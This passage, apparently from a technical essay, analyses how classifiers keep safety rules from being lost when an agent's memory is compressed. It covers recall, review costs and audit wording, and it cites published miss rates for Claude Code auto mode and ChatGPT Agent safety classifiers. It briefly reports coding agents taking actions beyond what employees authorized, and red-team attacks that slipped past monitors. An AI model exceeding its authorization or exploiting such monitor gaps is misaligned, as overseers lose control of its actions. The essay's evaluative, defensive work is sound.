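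However, removing false flags can also remove true ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage, which rechecks only what the first has flagged, reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. The second stage therefore let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first had caught.

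At that rate, an automatic check of the flagged items in the example would release 13 of the 118 constraints, more than the classifier missed. The two automatic steps recover only four constraints, so the check would cancel their benefit if it wrongly released more than 3.4% of the 118.

Asking users to approve each risky action is a weak substitute for finding the missing rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. The researchers replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers rejected 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were busy with their coding tasks, so the result does not predict how well a dedicated auditor would do.

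### When reading becomes the best first step

If the operator can take only one step, the best choice depends on how serious it is to lose a rule. The table assumes that every missed rule is eventually lost.

| Cost of one lost rule | Best single step |
|---|---|
| Below $0.64 | Lower the threshold |
| $0.64 to about $19 | Use abstention |
| Above about $19 | Read the whole soft lane |

Reading recovers five more constraints than abstention and costs about $94 more, so the second boundary is about $19 per additional constraint. Losing the record of a drug allergy or a rule about deleting production data would cost far more than that. An operator with constraints this serious and an unchanging memory of 1,000 items should therefore pay for reading first.

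The prices are invented, but the calculation is easy to repeat with real ones. Finding one missed constraint by reading costs roughly the price of reading one item divided by the share of unread items that are missed constraints. At 17 cents an item, that is $17 if the share is 1% and $170 if it is 0.1%.

### A short configuration file

The median configuration file in Zerhoudi and colleagues' collection is about 300 tokens long. If it has 20 items and the usual share of constraints, it contains two or three. With a recall of 0.93, the classifier misses at least one constraint in about one such file in six.

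The simplest protection is to keep the whole file word for word, which works even if the classifier misses every rule in it. Compressing the file to half its length would save only 150 tokens per call, or 15 cents over 1,000 calls at the assumed price. Keeping it whole costs about 90 cents for each missed rule it protects.

Having a person read the file at 10 seconds an item costs about $3.30, or $19 per missed rule. That person can mark the rules and let the software shorten the rest. The operator pays for the reading once and for the kept tokens on every call, so reading becomes cheaper than keeping the tokens after about 22,000 calls.

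The operator should keep everything in a short file if a lost rule costs more than about 90 cents, and have someone read the file if many agents will use it. A lower threshold and abstention are useful mainly for rules that arrive later, in chat messages or documents.

### A store of 100,000 items

Suppose the store is 100 times as large as the example, with the same proportions, and grows by 500 items a day. The classifier misses 900 constraints at the start. Lowering the threshold and allowing abstention leaves 500 of them among 52,500 unread items in the soft lane.

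Finding each of these missed rules by reading still costs about $17.50, but the work would take 146 hours, or about 18 working days, and compaction could delete many of the rules before anyone reached them. The automatic steps should therefore come first, even if a lost rule costs far more than $19, because they protect an item as soon as it enters the store. A second detector could follow. At the 0.67 seconds per item that Zerhoudi and colleagues measured for gpt-5.4-mini, checking the whole store one item at a time would take about 19 hours, or less with many checks running at once.

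In a store this large, the hard lane would contain 47,500 items, or 950,000 tokens, which is about as much as the largest context windows that Salle and colleagues tested can hold. The software would therefore have to keep most of the store outside the context window and retrieve items when the agent needs them. An item flagged unnecessarily would then take up space in the context window only when its topic comes up, but it may push a more useful item out of the results.

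People should start with the sources where the largest share of unflagged items are missed constraints. If that share is 3% for a hospital's own manuals, each missed constraint costs about $6 to find. If it is 0.1% for web pages, each costs about $170 to find. When a missed constraint costs the hospital $50, reading the manuals is worthwhile, but reading the web pages is worthwhile only when that figure is above $170. Reading all the new soft-lane items would take about 44 minutes a day.

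The operator also needs a separate random sample to measure recall. Suppose people read 300 flagged items and 300 soft-lane items, and find 188 constraints in the first group and three in the second, which is about what this store would produce on average. The method Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for sampling both groups then yields a lower limit on recall of 87%, with 95% confidence. True recall is 96%. Reading 3,000 soft-lane items instead of 300 would raise the lower limit to about 93% and take about seven and a half more hours.

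New kinds of items can make these figures out of date. Sandoval and Topcu have the operator keep checking that the classifier still meets a minimum level of performance. When their monitor detects a change, people label new examples, and the software adjusts the layer that corrects the classifier. It accepts the adjustment only if recall and the share of harmless items blocked stay close to their earlier levels on examples set aside for testing. In 100 simulated changes, this worked 79 times within a fixed labelling budget and 87 times when only the supply of data limited the labelling. The remaining cases required retraining the classifier itself.

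### How developers report miss rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published miss rates for safety classifiers along with some of their limits. These classifiers check actions or conversations instead of agent memory, but they show why a miss rate needs a description of the test. The figures for Claude Code's auto mode depend heavily on which dangerous actions the classifier saw:

| Test | Dangerous cases | Missed |
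|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what employees had authorized | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | 7% |

The first two rows describe an earlier version of the classifier, so the tests alone do not explain the differences. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says the sample is small because such actions are rare and someone has to notice and label them. If 17% means nine of 52, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic warns that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

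Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo, an AI safety company, designed the attacks to find weaknesses. The figure also calls for caution because it combines attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier with attacks it did not use. On the unused attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version's miss rate on these attacks was also 12%, the new version's would be about 8%.

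OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a system card from July 2025, describes two classifiers that work in sequence to block dangerous biological information. OpenAI set the first one's threshold to find at least 95% of biology-related content. That classifier's recall was 96.0% and its precision 73.7% on synthetically labelled data resembling ordinary use. The second classifier decides whether that content is dangerous. Its recall was 83.8% and its precision 64.7% on difficult cases labelled by biology experts, including some that an earlier version had missed. OpenAI acknowledges that favouring recall will sometimes block safe uses.

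The second classifier receives only what the first passes on, so a miss by either one lets the content through, and neither recall figure describes the whole system. If both figures applied to the same content and the errors were independent, the combined recall would be 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%. But the two tests used different material, so the real figure could be higher or lower. An operator who uses several classifiers should measure the recall of the whole sequence on one set of cases.

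### Wording the claim

The caption of the main diagram in Zerhoudi and colleagues' paper describes TypeCompact as a method that "compresses without dropping safety rules". Their results support a narrower statement:

In 50 public agent configurations compressed to half their length, TypeCompact kept every item its classifier had labelled a constraint, according to an automatic keyword test. In a separate test, the SafetyMargin classifier recognized 93% of 200 sentences stating safety rules.

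The lower 95% confidence limit for that 93% would be about 89% if the 200 sentences were independent. The actual limit is probably lower, because the sentences are 50 rules, each written in four ways. Neither test supports a recall figure for a particular hospital or company.

An operator who audits a particular memory can make a more useful claim. Suppose the operator of the example memory uses both automatic steps, has people read all 188 flagged items, and removes the false flags. People then read a random 300 of the 525 remaining soft-lane items, find three constraints and move them to the hard lane. The sample limits the misses to ten, including those three, so at most seven remain. The hard lane contains 121 constraints, which gives a recall of at least 121/128, or 94%. Instead of "all safety rules are preserved", the operator could write:

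> On 1 October 2026, we audited the 1,000 items in this agent's memory. With 95% confidence, at least 94% of the safety rules were on the list that the software keeps word for word. The software may reword or delete up to seven other safety rules. Two reviewers used the attached definition to decide which items were safety rules. The software can keep the full list only if it has at least 8,160 tokens, and it stops with a warning if it has fewer. This result does not cover items added after the audit. It no longer applies if we change the classifier or its prompt, raise its threshold, or give the agent new tools or new kinds of documents. We have not tested whether the agent obeys the rules it keeps.

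The 94% limit holds only if the reviewers recognized every constraint they read. If they recognized only 90% of those in the soft-lane sample, it would fall to about 93%.

The operator can make a stronger claim about a rule that other software enforces. If an agent's account has read-only access to an inbox, the operator can state that the agent cannot delete email through that account. That claim depends on the access settings, so the operator should test them and check them again after any change to the account.
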